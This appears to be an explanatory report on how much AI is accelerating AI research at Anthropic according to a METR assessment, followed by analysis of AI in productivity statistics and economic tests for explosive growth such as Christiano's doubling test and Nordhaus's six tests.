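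METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. Training compute kept growing, but the earlier trend already included its usual growth. Hiring is harder to rule out. Of the 11 researchers METR quotes, one said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and another ranked it among the two biggest. A third preferred an explanation that did not involve AI, which Anthropic redacted. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much AI contributed.

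AI's help was easier to see in day-to-day work. According to one researcher, trying an idea used to take a day or two of coding, so some experiments were not worth running. With AI, people tried far more ideas. AI could not yet, without people, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described early signs that it might soon. The acceleration METR measured therefore came mostly from people working with AI rather than AI replacing them.

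The AI Futures Project turned METR's judgement into a single number. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimate an AI-attributable acceleration of 1.7, meaning that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast as the historical rate. A simple calculation gives almost the same result. If the total acceleration is 2 and AI accounts for 80% of it on a logarithmic scale, AI's part is

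2<sup>0.8</sup> ≈ 1.74,

and the other causes contribute 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or about 1.15. The two factors multiply to 2. Taking 80% of the extra pace by simple addition would give 1.8.

This was much faster than the group had expected. Less than three months earlier, the probability of an acceleration of at least 1.7 by November 2026 was below 4% under even the most aggressive version of its model. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. But the 1.7 figure is no more reliable than the two METR judgements it depends on. If the total acceleration were 1.4 and AI caused half of it, the same calculation would give only 1.2.

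Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that part of the recent speed-up came from better returns on research effort, such as the gains from reinforcement learning, rather than from more effort. People who think AI supplied less additional labour than METR believes should therefore raise their estimate of how much progress each unit of research effort brings.

### What Anthropic redacted

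Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR was allowed to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to protect confidential information that could help other developers go faster.

| Readers can examine | Readers cannot examine |
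|---|---|
| AECI scores, including those of unreleased models | key intermediate measures of progress |
| The effect of different statistical choices | estimates of algorithmic progress |
| Selected comments from researchers | details of bottlenecks and forecasts |
| METR's conclusions and stated uncertainty | much of the evidence for AI's share |

dprkay could refit the public chart within days. Nobody outside can do the same for the figure of 80%, since the reasons for it are largely missing. Access to the rest would not necessarily settle the matter either. METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine them.

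Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His agreement gives some support to the general finding, although Anthropic has an interest in how the public sees its rate of progress, particularly while it prepares to sell shares.

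METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, Chan and Huamani report. Anthropic did provide free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticises redactions. Midway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

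### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated research

The size of the acceleration matters for Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that commits the company to stronger precautions as its models become more dangerous. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the threshold in the version that took effect in July 2026. Anthropic meets it when both conditions hold:

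- The company observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The acceleration is plausibly attributable to AI's automation of research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That conclusion depends on how we read the condition about AI. If AI only has to be a plausible main cause of the doubling, an overall pace of 2 times the baseline with 80% due to AI is enough. If AI alone has to double the pace, its contribution of 1.7 times falls short, and the overall pace would have to reach about 2.4 times the baseline at the same share. The conclusion also depends on the comparison period, since a baseline that includes an unusually slow stretch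 would make the threshold look closer than one that uses only the fastest sustained rate.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of 2. In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true factor exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

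The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates. A statement that the factor is below 2 can accurately report the central estimate but leave readers unaware that the company may have crossed its own threshold. METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe.

In a securities filing in early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic's policy allows this because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. Outsiders cannot check the forecasts, however, because Anthropic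 redacted them, along with other material, from METR's report.

Other developers have set different thresholds. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 had two levels for AI self-improvement. A model reached the "high" level if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, relative to their 2024 baseline. One way to reach the "critical" level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 set its threshold at a substantial acceleration of AI progress over historical rates, but gave no number.

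A twofold pace would therefore meet Anthropic's numerical test and arguably satisfy Google DeepMind's wording, but it would fall far short of OpenAI's fivefold test. These differences make it unwise to compare companies by which ones have announced crossing a threshold.

### From a doubled pace to labour uplift

Cotra works backwards from a doubled pace of progress to the required researcher uplift in three steps.

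AI speeds up software progress but not the growth of training compute. If software was responsible for a share *s* of past progress, doubling the total means speeding up software by a factor of

(1 + *s*) ÷ *s*.

This is 2.5 if software used to supply two thirds of progress, and 3 if it supplied half. Cotra also gets 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share in it are uncertain.

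Cotra uses the same kind of Cobb-Douglas function as Greenblatt, but gives researchers' labour and experiment compute equal exponents of 0.5. If experiment compute follows its old trend, labour has to be multiplied by the square of the desired speed-up. Making software progress two to three times as fast therefore requires a four- to ninefold uplift in labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Suppose that at the old pace, each year of progress doubled the labour needed for the next year's progress, and that hiring and growing computing power made up for this. After a year at twice the pace, the company has made two years of progress, so the required labour has quadrupled. Hiring and computing power still cover only one doubling, so AI has to cover the other. If an uplift of 5 was enough at the start, it would have to rise to 10 to sustain the faster pace. Cotra's best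 guess is that the uplift needed after several months of accelerated progress is about 10, though she thinks it could be substantially more or less.

### Why code volumes gave a lower uplift

The estimates from Anthropic's code were much lower, and Kwa's central figure was about 2.5. In Greenblatt's formulas, an uplift of 3.5 is enough to double research speed, but doubling the pace of AI progress requires an uplift of 5.3, which is within Cotra's range.

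Kwa also used code from the second quarter of 2026, while METR's judgement refers to October, when Anthropic's staff had better models. He counted only the gain from coding agents, but AI may also have helped researchers choose experiments or interpret results, and neither would necessarily produce more code.

The remaining difference arises because the two calculations run in opposite directions. Kwa starts with one of the inputs to research and estimates its value. Cotra starts with faster progress and calculates how much labour would explain it, so any error in the measured pace or in AI's share of the acceleration produces a larger error in the uplift. The table applies both sets of exponents to the range METR would not find surprising. It assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration and that software used to supply two thirds of progress, and it does not adjust for ideas becoming harder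 to find.

| Overall pace | AI's part | Uplift with Greenblatt's exponent (0.55) | Uplift with Cotra's exponent (0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.2× | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2× | 1.7× | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 3× | 2.4× | 7.9 | 9.7 |

METR's judgement is therefore compatible with an uplift anywhere from below 2 to almost 10, even before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is within this range, so it does not contradict METR's. The gap between 2.5 and 10 is much smaller if the pace is somewhat below 2 and diminishing returns have been mild.

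Cotra finds some support for the higher figure in Anthropic's informal polls. In October, staff who voted with emoji reactions on Slack said on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Programmers have overestimated their speed before, and in METR's survey of technical workers, gains in value were only about half to two thirds as large as gains in speed. If Anthropic's staff judged their speed correctly, that ratio would mean an uplift of 6 to 8.

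The calculation also assumes that extra labour can partly make up for a shortage of computing power. If experiments were a strict bottleneck, no amount of labour could have doubled the pace while computing power grew as before. Davidson regards the recent acceleration as evidence against a strict bottleneck, though this holds only if AI labour caused the acceleration. He thinks computing power could still become a bottleneck at higher speeds.

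### Signs of further acceleration

In an intelligence explosion, repeated assessments against the same baseline should show the ratio rising from 2 to, for example, 3 and then 5, with AI responsible for most of each increase.

The ratio may be rising. dprkay's guess of 1.5 for much of 2026 and 2 more recently would be consistent with a rise, and in one calculation Lifland and colleagues assume that AI's part grew from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November. But these are judgements about a few months, and they rely on the same small set of models. The interval around the main estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, so even a result of 2.5 in the next assessment could be due to chance.

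METR published its assessment only a week after the study ended, which is fast compared with economic statistics. AECI itself reacts more slowly, because researchers first have to learn to use a better model, then their discoveries have to go into the next training run, and only the finished model gets a score. dprkay expects improvements in pretraining, the main stage of training, to take perhaps three to six months longer to appear than improvements in the later stages. If a model released to staff in October had begun to speed up research greatly, AECI might not show it until well into 2027.

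The internal measures that Anthropic redacted might show a change sooner. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) highlights METR's finding that no obvious bottleneck would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's analysis of the bottlenecks is not public, so outsiders would have to wait for later models' scores to find out whether METR was right.

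## AI in national productivity statistics

AI models raise economic output only once people use them, even if Anthropic's are improving twice as fast as before. National statistical agencies measure output per hour worked across whole countries. In the US, it was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, close to its average growth of 2.2% a year since 1947. Economists disagree about whether any of this growth comes from AI. Their estimates of AI's effect on productivity over a decade range from under 1% to about 20%, and the lowest are too small to ever confirm with these statistics.

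### Labour productivity and TFP

Labour productivity is output divided by hours worked. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes it every quarter for nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Glaser, Meyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* that the measure leaves out government, most nonprofit organisations and private households, because statisticians estimate their output mainly from the inputs used to produce it. If AI helps a teacher at a state school do more, this measure will not show it.

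Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in capital and labour does not explain. Growth accounting calculates it from

output growth = TFP growth + *α* × capital growth + (1 − *α*) × labour growth,

where *α* is capital's share of total costs. Labour growth has two parts, growth in hours and growth in labour composition, which allows for changes in the workforce's age, education and sex. Subtracting the growth in hours from both sides gives

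labour productivity growth = TFP growth + *α* × (capital growth − hours growth) + (1 − *α*) × composition growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports that output grew by 2.6% in 2025 and hours by 0.4%, so labour productivity grew by 2.2%. Capital grew by 2.7%, or 2.3% per hour worked. With a capital share of about 0.39, the extra capital contributed 0.9 percentage points (0.39 × 2.3) to labour productivity growth. Labour composition contributed another 0.4 points. That leaves 0.9 points for total factor productivity, or 0.8 in the official calculation, which uses unrounded numbers.

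Because TFP is a remainder, it includes new technology, better management, economies of scale, shifts of resources between companies, and errors in the other figures. The accounts do not list AI separately. A company that buys AI chips for a data centre adds to capital, which raises labour productivity. TFP rises only if the economy gets more output than the additional capital and labour would normally produce.

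### Recent US figures and their revisions

The table gives US labour productivity growth for the last five quarters as annual rates, meaning how much productivity would grow if each quarter's pace continued for a year.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 1.9% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.6% | 2.5% |
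| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | – | 2.9% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | – | 2.2% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), published on 8 December, put US productivity growth in the third quarter of 2026 at 4.9%. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) had reported the first estimate a month earlier. The bureau lowered its figure for the fourth quarter of 2025 from 2.8% to 1.8% in March 2026, as FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported, and then to 1.6% in May, according to investingLive (2026). It raised its figure for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2% in March, but must have lowered it by December, when it called 4.9% the highest rate since 2020.

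Revisions of this size are normal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the third estimate of a quarter's growth differs from the first by between −1.0 and +1.4 points about 80% of the time. Later revisions are larger. Glaser and colleagues found that, for 2000 to 2015, the estimate five years later differed from the first by 1.64 points on average. Comparisons with the same quarter a year earlier are more reliable, and their early revisions are less than a third as large.

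Revisions can also change the trend. In March 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of hours worked for six quarters in a row but left output unchanged. This raised measured productivity and helped lift its average growth since late 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The average is now 2.3%, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019.

TFP growth varies even more. According to FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, it was 3.9% in 2021, −1.1% in 2022, 1.6% in 2023, 1.5% in 2024 and 0.8% in 2025. The pandemic and the recovery explain much of the swing in the first two years.

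### Hulten's theorem

Most forecasts of AI's effect on TFP use a result that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. For a small improvement in one part of the economy,

gain in TFP ≈ that part's share of total costs × the cost saving.

Suppose an economy spends $100 on production, including $5 on bookkeeping. If AI makes bookkeeping 20% cheaper, the economy can make the same things for $99, so total factor productivity (TFP) rises by about 1%. We don't need to know how bookkeeping interacts with other work to calculate this, because its cost already reflects how much the economy depends on it.

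The theorem assumes that prices reflect costs, and it is exact only for very small changes. A large improvement changes the shares. If bookkeeping became free and the economy needed no more of it than before, the gain could not exceed about 5%, however good the AI was. The gain could be larger if cheap bookkeeping let companies do things they had never done before.

### Acemoglu's estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), applied the theorem to AI in 2024. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets out his four inputs:

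- Tasks that AI could affect account for 20% of GDP.
- Over ten years, it will be profitable to use AI for 23% of these tasks.
- AI saves 27% of the labour cost of a task.
- Labour makes up 53.5% of the cost of the affected work.

Multiplying the first two factors gives 4.6% of GDP (0.20 × 0.23). Multiplying that by the other two gives a TFP gain of 0.66% over ten years, or about 0.07 percentage points a year. In an early draft, Acemoglu estimated a gain of 0.71%, which he reduced to 0.55% because he expected AI to save less on tasks that are hard to learn.

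The 27% is the average of two experiments from the early years of generative AI. According to *AI Economics* (2026), professional writers finished about 40% faster with AI, and call-centre workers resolved 14% more problems per hour. The 23% comes from a study of where it would be cost-effective to replace human vision with computer vision, using cameras and software. That figure is a weak guide to language models because a company can start using them without installing equipment.

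Making AI better at the same tasks would not change the conclusion much. If AI did them for free, the cost saving would rise from 27% to 100%, but the gain would still be only 2.5% over ten years. The formula gives a large effect only if AI takes on a much larger share of the economy's work.

### Higher estimates

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in 2024 and got a gain ten times as large. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), written at Anthropic's research institute, considers three scenarios for the years to 2030.

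| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Korinek: modest | Korinek: substantial | Korinek: extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could affect, share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of these for which people use AI | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Cost saving per task | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Gain in TFP | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
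| Period | 10 years | 10 years | 6 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Gain per year, in percentage points | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

Aghion and Bunel's tenfold difference is the product of differences of threefold in the tasks AI could affect, 2.2-fold in use and 1.5-fold in savings, and a small difference in the labour share, though none of their inputs is extreme. Korinek and colleagues enter the savings as logarithms, which gives somewhat larger gains than multiplying the percentages in the table. Their estimated effects on GDP are larger than those on TFP because GDP also includes what additional capital produces. Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) gives GDP in 2030 as 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% higher than without AI.

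*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gives one of the highest estimates, about 20% over ten years. It assumes that AI will make people 175% more productive at the affected tasks, averaged over the decade. Someone who is 175% more productive needs 36% of the original time (1 ÷ 2.75), a saving of 64%. Using 64% instead of 175%, with the other inputs unchanged, reduces the estimated gain to about 7%. Using the logarithm of the productivity ratio (ln 2.75) gives about 12%. Hulten's theorem does not establish which version is right for changes this large.

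The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports some of Acemoglu's inputs better than others. His cost saving still looks reasonable for AI that assists a person. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts typical gains at 15–30% in workplace experiments and 20–60% in controlled studies. Most of this research predates agents that do a whole task by themselves, which could save much more. *AI Economics* also supports his figure of 20% for the share of work AI could affect, because the tasks people use Claude for account for a similar share of US wages. However, current use is closer to a lower limit on what AI could affect than to a forecast for ten years ahead. The share of tasks for which AI is profitable is the least certain input, since it depends on how fast AI prices fall and how reliable agents become.

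Acemoglu has changed his view of AI technology more than his view of its economic effect. According to the current version of *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), he acknowledged in October 2026 that agents had arrived faster than he expected but maintained that companies were still slow to adopt AI in production.

*Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu's estimate leaves out the most important way AI could raise productivity, by speeding up research. Hulten's theorem counts the cost that AI saves on research, but a new drug or material can be worth far more than it cost to discover. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) includes this possibility in its estimates of AI's contribution to productivity growth in the United States and Europe. The objection is sound, but estimates that include research must assume how much faster it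 will go, and there is less evidence for this than for the time people save on ordinary tasks.

### From hours saved to measured output

Surveys can measure AI's effect on ordinary work without assuming which tasks it affects. Bick, Blandin and Deming asked a representative sample of US workers in November 2024 how much time generative AI had saved them in the previous week. Users reported saving 5.4% of their working hours, a little over two hours in a 40-hour week. The average saving across all workers, including those who did not use AI, was 1.4% of working hours.

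If everyone spent the saved time on equally productive work, the economy would in effect have 1.4% more labour. Labour's share of costs is about 0.61, so output would rise by about 0.9% (0.61 × 1.4) without additional capital. Generative AI had been in wide use for about two years at the time, so the gain averages less than half a percentage point a year. If workers used only half of the saved time productively, the gain would be about 0.2 points a year.

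Time saved may also not show up in the statistics. To measure hours worked, the Bureau of Labor Statistics takes the hours that employers pay for, subtracts paid leave and adds unpaid overtime. An employee who finishes a report two hours early and spends the time reading the news still counts as having worked a full day. Labour productivity rises only if the employee produces more or the employer pays for fewer hours. METR's trial with programmers showed that people may also believe AI has saved them time when it has slowed them down.

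Denmark offers a better test than the United States because researchers can link survey answers to official records of each person's pay and hours. Humlum and Vestergaard did this for workers in 11 occupations in which AI chatbots are especially useful. Users reported saving about 3% of their time on average. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) notes in its review of the evidence that chatbots nevertheless had only small effects on earnings and hours. Earnings don't measure output directly, and an employer might keep the whole gain, but larger time savings would probably have had some visible effect on hiring, hours or pay. The Danish data cover 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much useful work.

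### Why real gains may not show

In 1987, the economist Robert Solow wrote that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". US labour productivity growth rose to 2.2% a year in the 1990s and 2.7% between 2000 and 2007, then fell to 1.5% over the next twelve years. Economists have proposed several reasons why the benefits of AI, like those of computers, might appear late and not last.

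Companies may adopt AI slowly. In a July 2026 essay, which Huxiu published in Chinese as *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作* (2026), Acemoglu gives the example of speech recognition. Dragon NaturallySpeaking was 95% accurate in 1997, but consumers gained almost nothing from the technology for the next twenty years because of company takeovers, badly chosen markets and incompatible software. AI agents may spread faster, since they can use existing programs and need less adaptation.

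Companies may also be making investments that statisticians do not record. Such investments can make measured productivity dip and then climb, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) call the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a chart. Suppose a company's 100 employees each produce one unit a year. The company then has five of them spend a year reorganising its work around AI. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, although the company has gained a better way of working. The next year, the five return to their usual jobs and all 100 employees produce 1.1 units each. Output rises to 110, so measured productivity grows by 16%, although the true improvement is 10%.

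Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that counting the unrecorded investment that went with computer hardware and software made US TFP almost 16% higher in 2017 than in the official figures. But people can also use the J-curve to excuse disappointing results for as long as nobody says when measured productivity should start to rise. A company that wastes a year on a failed AI project shows the same dip in measured productivity as one that invests the year well.

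GDP also omits most of the value of free services. Stanford HAI estimates the US consumer surplus from generative AI at $172 billion a year, or roughly half a percent of GDP. Counting it would have added about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth over the three years or so in which it built up. GDP misses much of the gain, too, when a service improves but its price stays the same. It missed the same kinds of value from search engines and online maps, so these omissions would hide an AI boom only if the unmeasured value were growing much faster than before.

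The other possibility is that the statistics show little because the gains are small. In his essay, Acemoglu argues that AI's impressive results come from settings with well-defined tasks, and that many studies find no marked rise in companies' productivity after they adopt AI. He expects AI to be able to take over less than 5% of work in the next ten years. The field studies of programmers give this view some support, since large increases in code led to much smaller increases in published software. For now, the official statistics cannot be used to distinguish small gains from hidden ones, because both would produce the same figures.

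### Whether AI is already visible

In January 2026, commentators began to credit AI with faster US growth. The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* linked productivity growth in the third quarter of 2025, first estimated at 4.9%, to heavy business investment in AI. In *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, Batten calculated that productivity had grown by 2.7% a year since the start of 2023, well above its trend. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* reported that productivity had strengthened across nonfarm businesses and that there was much discussion of a revival.

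AI is unlikely to have started the acceleration in productivity growth. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, only a few weeks before growth picked up, so very few companies can have been using it productively by then. Recovery from the very weak figures of 2022 is a simpler explanation, although AI could have helped to sustain the acceleration.

The Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search company, reports that TFP growth fell from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, even though AI investment may be raising labour productivity. If AI were making the whole economy more efficient, we would expect TFP growth to rise. However, the 2025 figure is preliminary, and a J-curve could produce the same slowdown.

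Data on capital do not show an unusual AI boom either, at least up to 2024. Software capital grew by 10.6% a year from 2019 to 2024, compared with 13.9% a year in the 1990s. Computer equipment grew by 5.0% in 2024, compared with 28.6% a year in the 1990s. AI companies have bought far more chips since then, but detailed figures for 2025 and 2026 do not exist yet.

The figures for late 2026 are stronger but uneven. Over the year to the third quarter, labour productivity rose by 5.0% in nonfinancial corporations and fell by 0.1% in manufacturing. Labour's share of output fell to 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Companies replacing workers with AI would produce this pattern, but so would high profits that had other causes. Comparing industries that use AI heavily with similar ones that do not would be more informative than any national total.

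*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do, and much less about how soon it will arrive. The forecasters in METR's small survey disagreed in the same way.

### How large an effect the statistics could detect

Suppose AI raises yearly TFP growth by *δ* percentage points, and growth normally varies around its average with a standard deviation of *σ* points, independently from year to year. To have an 80% chance of finding the effect at the usual 5% significance level, we need about

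*n* = (2.8 × *σ* ÷ *δ*)<sup>2</sup>

years of data. Recent TFP growth suggests a *σ* of about 0.4 if we use only 2023 to 2025, and 1.8 if we include the two years affected by the pandemic. The table uses 1 as a compromise.

| Estimate | Effect on yearly TFP growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 points | 1,600 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 0.51 points | 30 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68 points | 17 |
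| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 2.10 points | 2 |

If Acemoglu is right, the statistics will never show AI's effect on productivity. An effect of one percentage point a year would take about eight years to detect, by which time AI would have raised TFP by 8%. Even the effect in the extreme scenario would take almost six years to detect if growth stayed as variable as it was from 2021 to 2025. These estimates are optimistic because the formula assumes we know what growth would have been without AI.

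That assumption is the weakest part of the calculation. Average TFP growth was 1.3% a year from 2000 to 2007 and 0.6% from 2007 to 2019, a change of 0.7 points that had nothing to do with generative AI. A lasting rise of the size Aghion and Bunel predict could therefore have another cause, and we could not determine the cause by collecting more years of national data. An effect of two points or more would be harder to attribute to other causes, because it would be larger than any of the differences between these long periods.

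We can learn very little from a single quarter. Growth of 4.9% is 2.7 points above the long-run average, but revisions over the five years after the first estimate have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and growth also changes for real reasons unrelated to AI. Growth from a year earlier, at 2.4%, is a more reliable measure.

The statistics are especially poor at detecting faster AI research. Statisticians usually value a company's in-house research at what it costs. If AI doubled a laboratory's useful findings without changing its budget, the national accounts would record the same investment as before. The additional findings would count only later, once they helped other companies produce more or led to products that customers bought.

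## Economic tests for explosive growth

National statistics are too noisy to reveal a small effect of AI, but growth of 20% a year would be visible almost at once. Economists and AI researchers have proposed several tests for explosive growth. Some measure growth itself, while others rely on signs that might appear earlier, such as higher interest rates or a rising share of income going to the owners of machines.

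### Christiano's doubling test

In AI research, "takeoff" means the period in which AI goes from a minor influence on the world to an overwhelming one. In 2018, the researcher Paul Christiano proposed a way to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. If the one-year doubling comes first, takeoff is fast.

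If output doubles in *n* years, its yearly growth rate is 2<sup>1/*n*</sup> − 1.

| Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 100% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 23 years (roughly the recent pace) | 3% |

Even a slow takeoff would therefore need growth about six times as fast as today's. AI Impacts, a research group, looked for historical cases in which world output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found none after 3000 BC, so the Industrial Revolution was slow by this standard. It did find earlier cases, but estimates of output from that time are little more than guesses.

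Christiano expected a slow takeoff because a weaker version of a technology is usually easier to build, and a weaker version of very powerful AI would already have large economic effects. But even a slow takeoff could feel abrupt. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which human output stays at 100 while the output of AI that can fully replace human workers triples every year.

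| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth on the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 2 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 3 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 4 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 6 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

Output falls just short of doubling between years 1 and 5, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make up the difference, so this takeoff barely counts as slow under Christiano's test. But growth rises from 7%, the first clearly abnormal figure, to 100% in only three years. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, growth could go from 1% to 11% to 100% in successive years, and the takeoff would count as fast.

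### Nordhaus's six tests

Other economic data might change before growth does. Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests for whether information technology was about to make growth accelerate without limit. In the January 2017 draft, Nordhaus dated the singularity to when growth passes 20% a year, which is nearly a doubling every four years.

The outcome depends on whether computers and software, which Nordhaus calls information capital, can take the place of labour and other inputs. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of substitution above 1), the economy uses more and more of the input that is improving fastest. If they are poor substitutes, the work that computers cannot do holds back the rest, and growth slows towards the rate at which labour grows. In Nordhaus's model,

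output growth = *α* × (*h* + *s* × *Y*/*K*) + (1 − *α*) × *n*.

- *α* is capital's share of income.
- *h* is the yearly improvement in the efficiency of capital.
- *s* is the share of output that people save and invest.
- *Y*/*K* is output per unit of capital.
- *n* is the growth of the labour force.

With good substitutes, *α* rises towards 1 and growth approaches *h* + *s* × *Y*/*K*. Better machines also raise *Y*/*K* every year, so the growth rate keeps rising. Suppose *α* has reached 1, machines improve by 10% a year, people invest 20% of output, and each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year. Growth is then 18% a year, rising to 32% after ten years and 69% after 20.

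Reaching that stage can take decades. Nordhaus ran a simulation with an elasticity of 1.25, a constant labour force and the same 10% improvement, and growth became extremely rapid only after about 70 years. By year 80, wages were growing by 200% a year, although nearly all income went to capital.

The table shows the results of the tests on US data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015.

| Test | Reasoning | Result |
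|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 | unlimited acceleration requires it | unclear: the estimates are close to 1 |
| Rising productivity growth | it is the main prediction of the model | negative: growth peaked in the 1950s |
| Rising capital share of income | capital replaces labour | positive: up almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 |
| Accelerating rise in capital relative to output | information capital piles up quickly | negative: the ratio had fallen slowly since 1960 |
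| Rising share of information capital in all capital | the fastest-improving input takes over | positive, but slow |
| Fast productivity growth outside information technology | unmeasured improvements in computers would show up in the industries that use them | negative |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. In his simulation, growth passed 20% when capital's share of income reached about 80%. If that share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years.

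Because an explosion involves accelerating growth, extending a straight line is a weak way to predict when one will occur. The tests can show that an explosion was not under way in 2015, but they are much weaker evidence on whether a new technology could start one later. A commenter in the forum thread *Are we approaching the singularity?* accepts some of the results as evidence against an early singularity. On economic arguments alone, the commenter would put the chance of one by 2100 below 50%, but would still give a meaningful probability to one happening soon.

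### The Transformation Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now runs a monthly version of such tests, called the Transformation Tracker. It keeps three of Nordhaus's indicators, namely productivity growth, the capital share and the share of information capital. It leaves out the other three:

- The elasticity of substitution is difficult to estimate consistently and in time.
- Capital relative to output could move either way. Some kinds of capital may multiply before automation raises output much, but later each unit of capital would produce more, as in Nordhaus's own formula, and the ratio would fall.
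- Nobody regularly publishes estimates of the productivity growth that official accounts miss, though the lab plans to add its own.

The lab added interest rates, energy use and a measure of how much labour remains in supply chains. Its readings of 1 July 2026 were:

| Indicator | Evidence of transformation |
|---|---|
| Output growth | neutral |
| TFP growth | neutral |
| Labour productivity growth | neutral |
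| Real interest rate over 10 years | mild |
| Capital share of income | strong |
| Network-adjusted capital share, electronics | neutral |
| Network-adjusted capital share, highest of any sector | neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D capital | mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business capital | strong |
| Energy consumption growth | neutral |
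| Electricity generation growth | mild |

To decide what counts as evidence, the lab compares each indicator with thousands of possible histories in which nothing special happened. "Thousands" stands for whatever number a computer can draw; the procedure is the same at any size:

1. Fit a straight trend to the data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997, together with a model of how long departures from the trend tend to last.
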